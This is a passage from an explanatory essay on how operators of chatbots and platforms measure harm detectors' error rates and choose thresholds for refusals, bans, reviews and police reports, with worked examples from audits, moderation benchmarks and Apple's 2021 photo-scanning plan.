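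The bias can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. The National Research Council found that studies of real polygraph examinations often had no independent way to establish who had lied, and that they included cases whose outcomes the examination itself had affected. Suppose two employees lie. One fails the test, and a long interrogation leads to a confession, which researchers record as a success for the polygraph. The other passes and never confesses, so nobody records a miss. The council judged that such studies were very likely to overestimate accuracy. An operator's records can overstate a detector's accuracy in the same way if the police search the homes of flagged users and sometimes find weapons, but nobody searches the homes of users the detector didn't flag.

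Catastrophes are too rare for an operator to estimate reliably what share of them its detector catches. Suppose an operator learns over several years that three of its users carried out attacks and that it had flagged one of them. Its observed recall is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Even if it had flagged nine of ten attackers, the interval would run from 55% to nearly 100%. By the time more cases accumulated, the operator would probably have replaced the detector, and the old cases would be weak evidence of the new one's recall.

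### Sampling what nobody flagged

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of unflagged cases, which works well for common harms. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the operator missed 5 harmful messages among the 936 it didn't act on. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about 53 harmful ones, enough to estimate reasonably well how many the operator misses overall.

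For very rare harms, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and a count of zero proves less than one might think. If the true rate of harmful cases is p, the probability of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication and might take that as proof of safety. They advised using it only for samples of more than 30.

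Suppose reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and find no attack plans. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged users could still be planning an attack. That is about 300,000 of the 999 million unflagged users, whereas the true number in the example is five. The reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 200 million people who had given the operator no reason to suspect them before they could expect to find one of the five.

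Reviewers' mistakes would also distort the result. If they wrongly judged one harmless user in 1,000 to be a planner, a sample of 10,000 would produce about ten apparent misses, none of them real. The operator would then conclude that it was missing about a million planners.

An operator can save effort by taking most of the sample from just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, but it must then correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the total. This method finds planners who nearly set off the alarm, but it provides little information about those who write so blandly that they score close to zero.

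### Following outcomes and hearing appeals

An operator can also wait and see what people do. Hospitals have an advantage because they can compare their predictions with later admissions and deaths. But health records leave out suicide attempts that nobody reports and people who die at their first attempt, according to the study of the early-warning system for suicide attempts. A patient who makes an unreported attempt looks like a false positive if the model flagged them and a true negative if it didn't.

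Precision also depends on the length of the follow-up, because a longer period gives a prediction more time to come true. Some of the studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed followed patients for only 30 days and others for more than a year. Where a study reported several periods, the reviewers used the longest, which gives the most favourable precision.

A chatbot operator usually learns much less about its missed cases than a hospital does. It may hear of an attack from the news and then find that the attacker had an account, but it won't hear of somebody who abandoned a plan, was arrested for something else, or used an account that investigators never traced. The attacks it hears of are likely to be the most publicised, and these may not resemble the others.

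Appeals mostly help operators count false alarms. A banned user who complains gives the operator a reason to look again, and the share of decisions the operator reverses is some measure of its mistakes. But some harmless people don't appeal, some harmful people do, and a reviewer can uphold a mistaken ban, as happened to the former teacher whom the BBC interviewed. People also can't appeal a report to the police if they don't know who made it.

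Nobody appeals because the operator failed to flag them. The nearest equivalent is a complaint from somebody else, such as a victim or a friend who has seen a threatening message. These complaints reveal cases that automated systems missed, but they depend on somebody seeing the message, so they are more likely to reveal a threat in a group chat than a plan that a user shares only with a chatbot.

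### Planting cases with known answers

Testers can write their own cases and check which ones the detector flags, rather than wait for real harm. Tuzhykov did this in October 2026 with Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service for screening messages on platforms with young users. He used 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations about fraud, gambling harm and bullying, roughly half of them harmful. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned and paid for the audit, though Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

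On English text, recall ranged from 84.9% for payment fraud to 94.1% for the recruitment of money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. Overall, the service missed about one harmful case in nine. But planted cases only measure how well a detector finds the harm that testers thought to write, in the style they used. Language models wrote all of these cases, and Claude and Google's Gemini wrote nearly all of them. Across all languages, recall was 93.6% on Claude's cases and 89.5% on Gemini's. On a small set by a third model, Qwen, it was 67.9%, or 19 of 28 harmful cases. That sample is too small to give a precise figure, but it suggests that the reported recall may be too high for messages from real people.

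Testers can also bias the result the other way by choosing hard cases. OpenAI tests how ChatGPT replies to people in distress with conversations selected because they are likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A detector's miss rate also depends on how hard the test cases are, so a detector that misses 20% of the hardest cases may be better than one that misses 5% of easy ones.

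The audit also found that recall depended on who wrote the message. The service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm. Tuzhykov sent these reports without using the service's settings for them, so a platform that used the settings might get different results. Still, a platform that relies on the service to pick out urgent messages could overlook many of the bystander reports that would have revealed its other misses.

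For gambling harm, the misses had a different cause. The scores separated the English cases perfectly, but the service still missed 14.4% of harmful cases because of how it turned scores into actions. A platform that measured only the quality of the scores would not have found this problem.

The service raised no false alarms in the English tests for gambling harm, payment fraud and romance scams, so its measured precision was 100%. But each test had only 115 to 118 harmless cases, and by the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.6%. Tuzhykov used the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious formula, which gives 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of a platform's messages were harmful and recall were at the low end of its range, only one flag in five would be correct.

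Social engineering, where fraudsters manipulate people into giving up money or information, had the highest false-alarm rate of any category, at 4.3% of harmless cases. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 95.7% for this category on the test set, where half of the cases were harmful. It would fall to about 18% if only 1% of cases were harmful. Most of the harmless cases were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. Tuzhykov expects more on platforms where people mostly talk about money, dating or games.

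One in five is a cautious bound, though, not the likeliest figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. It recommends starting from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the count is zero. For the 118 harmless gambling messages, a prior that treats every false-positive rate as equally plausible gives an average estimate of 0.8%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.4%. If 1% of messages were harmful, about half of the flags would be right on the first estimate and about two-thirds on the second. The article therefore favours a prior based on real information, such as the false-positive rates of similar detectors.

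A larger test would make the choice of prior matter less. By the rule of three, an operator would need 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show that its false-positive rate was below 0.1%. In the billion-user example, half of the flags would be right at a false-positive rate of one in 10.5 million. To show that its rate was below that, the operator would need more than 30 million harmless cases without a false alarm.

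## Where should the line go when one miss could be a catastrophe?

Even an operator that knew both of its error rates exactly would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. Decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold, but someone must first judge how bad each error is, which is harder than the algebra. When a miss could lead to a massacre, following the formula can mean intervening against people who are almost certainly harmless.

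### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the operator knows about it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the operator intervenes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Intervening is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

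which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs needn't be in money, since only their ratio matters. The cost ratio is the number of false positives that somebody judges to be as bad as one miss. At a cost ratio of 1 the break-even probability is 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 0.01%.

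Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a version for likelihood ratios, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. An operator should intervene when

likelihood ratio > (share of harmless cases / share of harmful cases) × (C_FP / C_FN)

In the earlier example, 100 of a billion chatbot users are planning an attack, so harmless users outnumber planners by 10 million to one. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a user is justified only if the evidence against them has a likelihood ratio of at least 1,000. The table applies the rule to the detector from that example, again assuming its scores follow bell curves.

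| Cost ratio | Break-even probability | Planners flagged (of 100) | Harmless users flagged | Average risk of a flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 66 | about 8,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 82 | about 65,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 92 | about 420,000 | 1 in 4,600 |

The break-even probability applies to the person whose evidence only just reaches the threshold. In the middle row, the average flagged user has a 1 in 800 chance of planning an attack, far above the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000. An operator that relied on this average might keep lowering the threshold until only one flag in 10,000 was right. The original detector was set at roughly that point, where it caught 95 planners and flagged a million harmless people. Compared with the middle row, it caught 13 more planners and raised about 935,000 more false alarms. That is roughly 70,000 for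 each extra planner, when the operator had decided to accept at most 10,000. The person right at that threshold had only about a 1 in 330,000 chance of planning an attack.

### Which costs to count

The formula should use the difference in cost between missing a case and catching it, because catching a case doesn't always prevent the harm. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives an example from lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a detected one still cost $4,361, so detection saved only $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, which made the cost ratio about 17. Dividing the full cost of a miss by the full cost of a false alarm would have overstated the ratio, at about 37.

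Similarly, if a police visit would stop only one attack in ten, a miss that looks 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should count as only 1,000 times as bad. The break-even probability then rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

Another mistake is to count the same lives twice. Elkan warns that people often measure different losses from different baselines. An operator that counts five deaths against a miss and five lives saved in favor of a catch has doubled the stakes and roughly halved its break-even probability.

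Even after deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the right threshold depends heavily on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel use a medical research estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it to a rather weak test with a d′ of 1. In the United States, where they put the prevalence at 0.05%, the test at its best threshold flags 1.6% of healthy people and catches 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the prevalence was 0.87%, it flags 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of cases.

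People often keep a threshold when its use changes. According to Swets and colleagues, the makers of early HIV tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose patients. A false positive, which had meant throwing away a pint of good blood, now meant further tests for an uninfected person. An operator makes the same mistake if it chooses a threshold for refusing requests and later uses the same threshold to decide whom to report.

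### Applying the rule to language models

The rule works only if the operator's scores are true probabilities. *Safety-Flag* found that all six general-purpose language models it tested were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores by a single number reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any verdicts.

Scores also need correcting for the base rate. Elkan proved a formula for this, which assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless cases differ from those in the training data but that each kind of case looks the same. Suppose a classifier was trained on messages, half of them harmful, and correctly gives one message a 99% chance of being harmful in that set. On a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, the same message has only a 50% chance. If one in 10 million were harmful, the chance would be about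 one in 100,000, which is below the break-even probability for a cost ratio of 10,000.

*Safety-Flag* also includes a cost formula for choosing between moderators. If π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is the cost ratio, the average cost of moderating one item, counted in false alarms, is

R = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Which of the six models has the lowest loss depends on both π and λ. Qwen2.5-32B does in most conditions, and OLMo-2-7B does when harmful content is rare. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest loss only when harmful content is common and misses are weighted heavily.

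The benchmark's comparison omits flagging nothing and flagging everything, two options that need no model. The table below adds them and uses the benchmark's published error rates to give the cost of moderating 100 items, five of them harmful.

| | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 12 | 36 | 2,714 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18 | 22 | 453 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 30 | 401 |
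| Flag nothing | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Flag everything | 95 | 95 | 95 |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, OLMo does the least harm of the models, but switching moderation off would do less than half as much. When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen is the best choice. When it is 1,000 times as bad, flagging everything does much less harm than using any of the models, because even Gemma's miss rate of 7.5% is too high. These figures come from each model's own yes-or-no verdicts, so an operator that set its own threshold on the scores might do better. The benchmark also treats its result for Qwen2.5-32B as only indicative, because that model ran under less uniform conditions than the others.

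### Caps and quotas

Operators who would rather not put a value on lives can instead cap the false-positive rate and catch as many harmful cases as the cap allows. Neyman and Pearson solved this problem. Swets and colleagues think this approach may suit situations where people can say that a false-positive rate of, for example, 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. A cap is also easier to check than a cost ratio, because false alarms are easier to count than misses.

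An operator can also cap the miss rate, but avoiding the last few misses means flagging many more harmless people. In the billion-user example, cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% would catch four more planners but flag about eight million harmless people instead of one million.

A cap on the false-positive rate still implies a cost ratio. In that example, the expected-cost rule would recommend a rate of 0.1% if a miss were about 330,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1,000 users were planning attacks instead of 100, the same cap would imply a ratio of 33,000. An operator that keeps its cap when the number of users planning attacks grows tenfold is therefore acting as if each missed attack were a tenth as bad.

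Other operators set the threshold by the number of cases their staff can read. At ten minutes per user, one reviewer can review about 12,000 users a year, so six reviewers could handle the 65,000 people flagged in the middle row of the first table. Starting with the highest scores catches the most planners for the effort, and flagging more users than staff can review adds no protection. But the threshold then depends on how busy the reviewers are. After a widely reported attack, many more people write about violence, and a message that would have reached a reviewer the week before may now be too far down the list to be read.

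### Protecting the innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the expected-cost rule a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. This threshold is roughly 9,000 times the break-even probability for an operator that thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

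Many people who quote Blackstone would reject this reading, because they don't think benefits to others can make up for wronging an innocent person. If the police break down a harmless man's door, he has a complaint against the company that reported him, even if the policy saves lives on average. On this view, an operator should act only on evidence about the particular person, such as a stated plan, and not on a faint statistical resemblance to past attackers, however many lives are at stake.

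The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) that a society should decide how bad each kind of error is and derive its standard of proof from that, instead of relying on a vague phrase like "beyond a reasonable doubt". He later stressed that guilty people who are acquitted often go on to hurt others, so a very demanding standard also harms innocent people.

Blackstone's ratio also doesn't limit the total number of errors. A court could try 900 guilty people and 100 innocent ones, acquit 500 of the guilty and convict 50 of the innocent. It would meet the ten-to-one ratio exactly while convicting half of the innocent people it tried.

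Courts punish people for what they have done, but an operator usually wants to know whether somebody is about to do something. The police can start an investigation on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. Blackstone's ratio therefore supports a high threshold for a permanent ban better than it supports one for a second look by a reviewer.

### Preparing for the worst

The precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, favours acting early. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version of the principle picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

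Applied to moderation, the argument is that probability estimates are least reliable where the harm is greatest. No operator has good data on how often a given kind of conversation precedes a massacre, so a rule that depends on that probability can look far more precise than it is. An operator can also reverse a mistaken ban but not a death.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions also carry grave risks, so the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If an operator ignores a threat, the worst outcome is a massacre. But if it calls the police about a harmless teenager, they might shoot him, and other users who hear about it might stop telling anyone that they are suicidal. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the decision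 also takes into account the costs and risks of the precautions.

In aviation, one precaution became a hazard. Swets and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because the alarms seriously distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Even so, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly asked for high recall without mentioning the false-positive rate, and manufacturers complied.

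### When the cost of a miss has no limit

Under the expected-cost rule, the break-even probability falls towards zero as the cost of a miss grows. An operator that thinks a miss is infinitely bad must therefore intervene against everyone, because nobody's chance of causing harm is exactly zero. In that case the rule also can't usefully compare detectors, because one that misses one attacker in a million has the same infinite expected cost as one that misses them all.

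Whether it is absurd to act on everyone depends on the action. Few people object when airports X-ray every passenger's bags. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a luggage explosives detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise five million false alarms for every bomb it found. If each false alarm led to a five-minute search, the searches would take about 48 years of passengers' time, which is less than one lifetime, but five million police raids to find one bomb would be intolerable.

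One reply is that real losses are finite, though this reply is much weaker for something like an engineered pandemic. If an attacker kills ten people and each death is as bad as 1,000 mistaken police visits, the attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken visits, and the break-even probability is a manageable 0.01%. By the same calculation, a pandemic that kills a billion people is as bad as a trillion mistaken visits, so an operator should call the police if the chance of such a pandemic is more than one in a trillion.

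Rarity offsets some of this, because the likelihood ratio an operator should require depends on both how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and the base rate. A harm that is 1,000 times worse but also 1,000 times rarer calls for the same strength of evidence. Kaivanto and Steel show that if the base rate is low enough, any finite change in how bad either error is hardly changes the threshold. But the base rate of a harm that has never happened is a guess, and guessing 1,000 times too high lowers the threshold as much as overestimating the harm of a miss by the same factor.

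Another reply is that the simple formula leaves out much of the harm of mass intervention, because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Police officers following up a million useless reports can't respond to real emergencies. Users may also move to services that don't monitor them, where nobody would notice a real plan. Each false alarm therefore does more harm as the total grows, so the best threshold doesn't fall as far. This reply works only if the harm of a miss is finite, since no finite harm from false alarms could outweigh an infinite one.

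According to Elkan, if wrongly flagging a harmless case does no more harm than leaving it alone, the best policy is to flag everything, even if a miss isn't especially harmful. An operator that worries only about misses is assuming that false alarms do no harm, perhaps without noticing.

People who believe in individual rights would instead limit what the operator may do before anyone calculates expected costs. An operator could rule out police reports without evidence of a specific threat, and use the expected-cost rule only to choose among the remaining interventions. It could still refuse almost any request for help with dangerous viruses, since a refusal only deprives the user of an answer. But defenders of rights disagree about whether such limits should hold when the stakes are extreme. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended strict limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but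 left open whether people may break them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

### Why accuracy data cannot settle the choice

Two operators with the same detector, users and data could choose different cost ratios from the first table without either making a factual mistake. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

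Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

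Jeffrey (1956) objected that scientists should only report how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which takes the same kind of judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

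An operator can't follow Jeffrey's advice because it has to either intervene or leave the user alone, but a company that sells a classifier can, by returning a score and letting customers choose the threshold. If the company also returns a yes-or-no flag, it has weighed false alarms against misses for its customers without knowing how much harm each would do them.

The score also depends on such judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, used studies of the toxic chemical dioxin to argue that researchers should consider the consequences of error at earlier stages too, such as when deciding whether to record a doubtful tumour as malignant. In moderation, people have to label ambiguous messages before a classifier can learn from them. If they label most of these messages harmful, the classifier will give similar messages higher scores, and more of them will exceed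 whatever threshold the operator chooses.

We can often work backwards from a threshold to the values that would justify it. Kaivanto and Steel do this for the convention in many sciences of accepting a 5% false-positive rate. By their figures, if a test has a d′ of 2 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, 5% is the right rate only if false hypotheses outnumber true ones by about 36 to one. They add that people may not have had these values in mind. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio behind their thresholds, or don't know that there is one.

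If an organisation doesn't choose a threshold, its staff may each choose their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks in them. A missed crack in a wing can bring down an aircraft, while a false alarm grounds one unnecessarily. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some technicians were worse at the job than others, but the spread also shows that the Air Force did not control how much evidence each one required. Moderators given a verbal standard such as "credible" may likewise each set their own threshold.

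## How do operators combine several thresholds?

Most operators use several thresholds because some interventions do far more harm than others when applied to a harmless user. They take mild, reversible actions on weak evidence and reserve drastic ones for strong evidence.

### Several actions for one score

The expected-cost rule shows how far apart these thresholds can be. Take one needless refusal as the unit of harm, and suppose an attack is a million times as bad. The figures in this table are invented:

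| Action | Harm to a harmless user | Share of attacks it prevents | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ban the account | 100 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Send the police | 10,000 | 50% | 2% |

Here the harm of a miss is the harm that the action would have prevented. In this example, a police visit does 10,000 times as much harm as a refusal, but its threshold is only about 200 times as high because police visits stop a much larger share of attacks than refusals do. If police visits stopped only 5% of attacks, their threshold would be about 17%.

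Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes two such thresholds. Meta removes content that breaks its rules on child exploitation, but disables the account that shared it when "the signals indicate malicious sharing by predators". Someone who shares an abusive image in outrage would presumably lose the post but might keep the account.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a milder action. OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company says follows safety guidelines more consistently. If the system misreads a user's mood, the user only gets an answer from a different model, so OpenAI can do this on weak evidence.

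### Allow, review or act

The simplest combination uses two thresholds on one score. The operator allows everything below the lower one, acts automatically on everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Costs determine where the two thresholds should go. Let r be the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Review is the cheapest choice when r is smaller than both p × C_FN, the expected cost of allowing the case, and (1 − p) × C_FP, the expected cost of acting on it, which happens when

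r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, and a review is a twentieth as bad as a false positive. The operator should review every case with a probability of harm between 0.5% and 95%. With no reviewers, it would have to use a single threshold of about 9%. The range narrows as the burden of a review grows, and in this example it disappears when a review is about 90% as bad as a false positive.

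An operator can also choose the pair by capping error rates instead of assigning a weight to each kind of error. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, did this for a hate speech detector. They required that the system allow no more than 5% of hateful posts and automatically flag no more than 10% of harmless ones. They tried 1,600 pairs of thresholds on 738 English examples and, among the pairs that met both caps, chose the one that sent the fewest posts to review. With that pair, the system allowed posts that scored below 0.031 and flagged those above 0.80.

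The upper threshold of 0.80 was the lowest they tried. The system flagged only 7.3% of the harmless examples, well under the cap, so lowering that threshold further might have avoided more reviews.

They then kept these thresholds and tested the system on 3,017 other posts, each in English, Tamil and code-mixed versions. The code-mixed version combined the two languages, as many bilingual people do when they write online.

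| | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

Rewriting a post in the mixed style changed the system's decision in about 27% of cases. For example, the system allowed the sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. The system allowed fewer hateful posts in the mixed style, but its false-positive rate exceeded the cap. On a platform with a million posts a day, the review queue would grow from 138,000 to 297,000. An operator that tracked only misses would think the system had improved.

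A program generated the mixed posts, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand, so real bilingual posts may give different results. The effect also depends on the detector. With another model, MetaHateBERT, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. A third, HateBERT, met both caps because they covered only automatic decisions and it sent every post in both versions to human reviewers.

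Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tested a rule that sent a post to review whenever the system treated its English and mixed-language versions differently. This cut the share of hateful posts allowed to 0.3% and the share of harmless posts flagged to 4.6%, but reviewers had to read 35.5% of posts. They warn that this kind of rule may bring more scrutiny and delay to communities that often mix languages.

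### A cascade for a billion users

A cascade is a series of checks in which each stage examines only what the stage before it flagged. Some filters that guard AI models work this way, as does the process OpenAI follows before making a police referral.

In the example of a billion chatbot users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, the detector flagged 95 planners and about a million harmless users. Suppose junior reviewers read all these cases and pass on 90% of the planners but only 1% of the harmless users. Senior reviewers then read the cases they receive and pass on the same percentages of each group.

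| | Planners still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Precision | Planners missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95 | about 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| Junior reviewers | 86 | about 10,000 | 0.85% | 14 |
| Senior reviewers | 77 | about 100 | 43% | 23 |

Each review has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), so two positive reviews multiply the odds that a flagged user is a planner by 8,100. Raising the detector's threshold until half of its flags were correct would have missed about 76 of the 100 planners. The cascade's precision is almost as high, and it misses only 23 because reviewers can use evidence that the detector didn't, such as the context of a remark.

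But a cascade never recovers a case that an earlier stage dropped, so each stage adds misses. The junior reviewers also do most of the work. Their million cases would take one person more than 80 years to read, while the senior reviewers' cases would take less than a year. If the monotony made the junior reviewers forward half of the planners instead of 90%, the cascade would catch about 43 planners instead of 77. Each stage also takes time, which matters if an attack is planned for the next day.

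A better first-stage detector shortens the review queue without missing more cases. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that OpenAI has released an image classifier for finding new child sexual abuse material, and that its scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

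Cutting flags by 48% while finding the same abusive images reduces false alarms by more than 48%. If the old tool flagged 100 images, of which 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find the 20. False alarms would fall from 80 to 32, or by 60%. Reviewers are still needed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one early partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures aren't comparable, because fal counted confirmed abuse material and invideo AI counted bans, and a case that doesn't lead to a ban isn't necessarily a false alarm.

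### When the stages make the same mistakes

The calculation for the billion users assumes that the stages err independently. This means the senior reviewers are no more likely to misjudge a harmless user whom the junior reviewers wrongly passed on than any other harmless user. The assumption is often untrue, because junior and senior reviewers read the same text.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 harmless users whom the junior reviewers pass on are crime writers whose drafts look exactly like real plans to every reader. The senior reviewers then pass on all 1,000, plus about 90 of the others. Precision is under 7% instead of 43%, even though only one in 1,000 of the detector's false alarms came from such a writer. In the extreme case, the senior reviewers always agree with the junior ones, and their stage neither adds misses nor clears any harmless users.

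Operators can reduce the problem by giving later reviewers different evidence, such as the user's behaviour over several months, and by hiding the earlier verdict from them. A reviewer who sees that a colleague marked a threat "credible" may find it hard to disagree.

An operator can also run two detectors on the same content. Suppose each has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. Acting when either detector raises an alarm gives 99.75% recall but nearly doubles the false-positive rate, to 0.2%. Acting only when both raise one lowers recall to about 90% and the false-positive rate to one in a million. An operator might use the "either" rule to decide what reviewers read and the "both" rule for automatic bans.

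### Apple's plan to count matches

An operator can also wait until it has several pieces of evidence, rather than passing one piece through several stages. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos for known child sexual abuse material as people uploaded them to iCloud. It would learn nothing about a user's matches until the account had about 30.

The check used hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a database of fingerprints of known illegal images. Apple designed its fingerprint, NeuralHash, to stay the same if somebody resized or slightly altered a picture. Because of that tolerance, an innocent picture could occasionally match by accident.

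Suppose this happens to one harmless photo in a million, and that somebody stores 100,000 photos. The expected number of accidental matches, m, is then 0.1. If the matches are independent, the chance of getting at least k of them is approximately

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

when k is much larger than m. The table shows what this means for a billion harmless accounts of that size:

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging an account | Accounts wrongly flagged |
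|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 77 |
| 8 | 1 in 4 trillion | almost certainly none |

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. On these assumptions, a threshold of eight matches would have been enough to meet that claim. Apple's threshold of 30 would have met it even for somebody with five million photos. The assumed rate of one accidental match per million photos was also pessimistic, because Apple had found only three in a test on 100 million photos.

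The weak point is again the assumption that false matches are independent. People often take dozens of nearly identical photos of one scene, and if one of them matched by accident, the others probably would too. Unless the system counted near-copies as one match, a single coincidence could have produced most of the matches needed to reach the threshold.

Apple planned to enforce the threshold with encryption. Each matching photo would carry a share of a key, and Apple could reconstruct the key only with enough shares. The method works like drawing a line through points. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one. A more complicated curve can require 30 points, so somebody with 29 would still know nothing about the key. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would be able to open reduced versions of the matching photos. It would check them with another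 fingerprint, and then a human reviewer would look at them. If the reviewer confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

A user with 29 known images would not have been flagged, although possessing even one is a serious crime. The effective threshold would have been somewhat higher than 30, because altered copies don't always match. If the system recognised 90% of known images, a user with exactly 30 would have had only a 4% chance of being flagged, while a user with 40 would almost certainly have been flagged. Newly produced abuse images would not have matched at all, and anyone could have avoided the check by turning off iCloud Photos.

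Within weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Someone might have used such images to push another person's account over the threshold. Apple replied that its additional, secret fingerprint check and human review would catch such images.

Privacy advocates raised a more basic objection, and Abelson, Anderson and other security experts argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that once a phone can search its owner's files, a government can demand that it search for other things, such as political images. Apple said it would refuse such demands and would only use fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. A threshold of 30 does little to answer this objection, because reducing accidental matches doesn't prevent a deliberate change in what the system looks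 for. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

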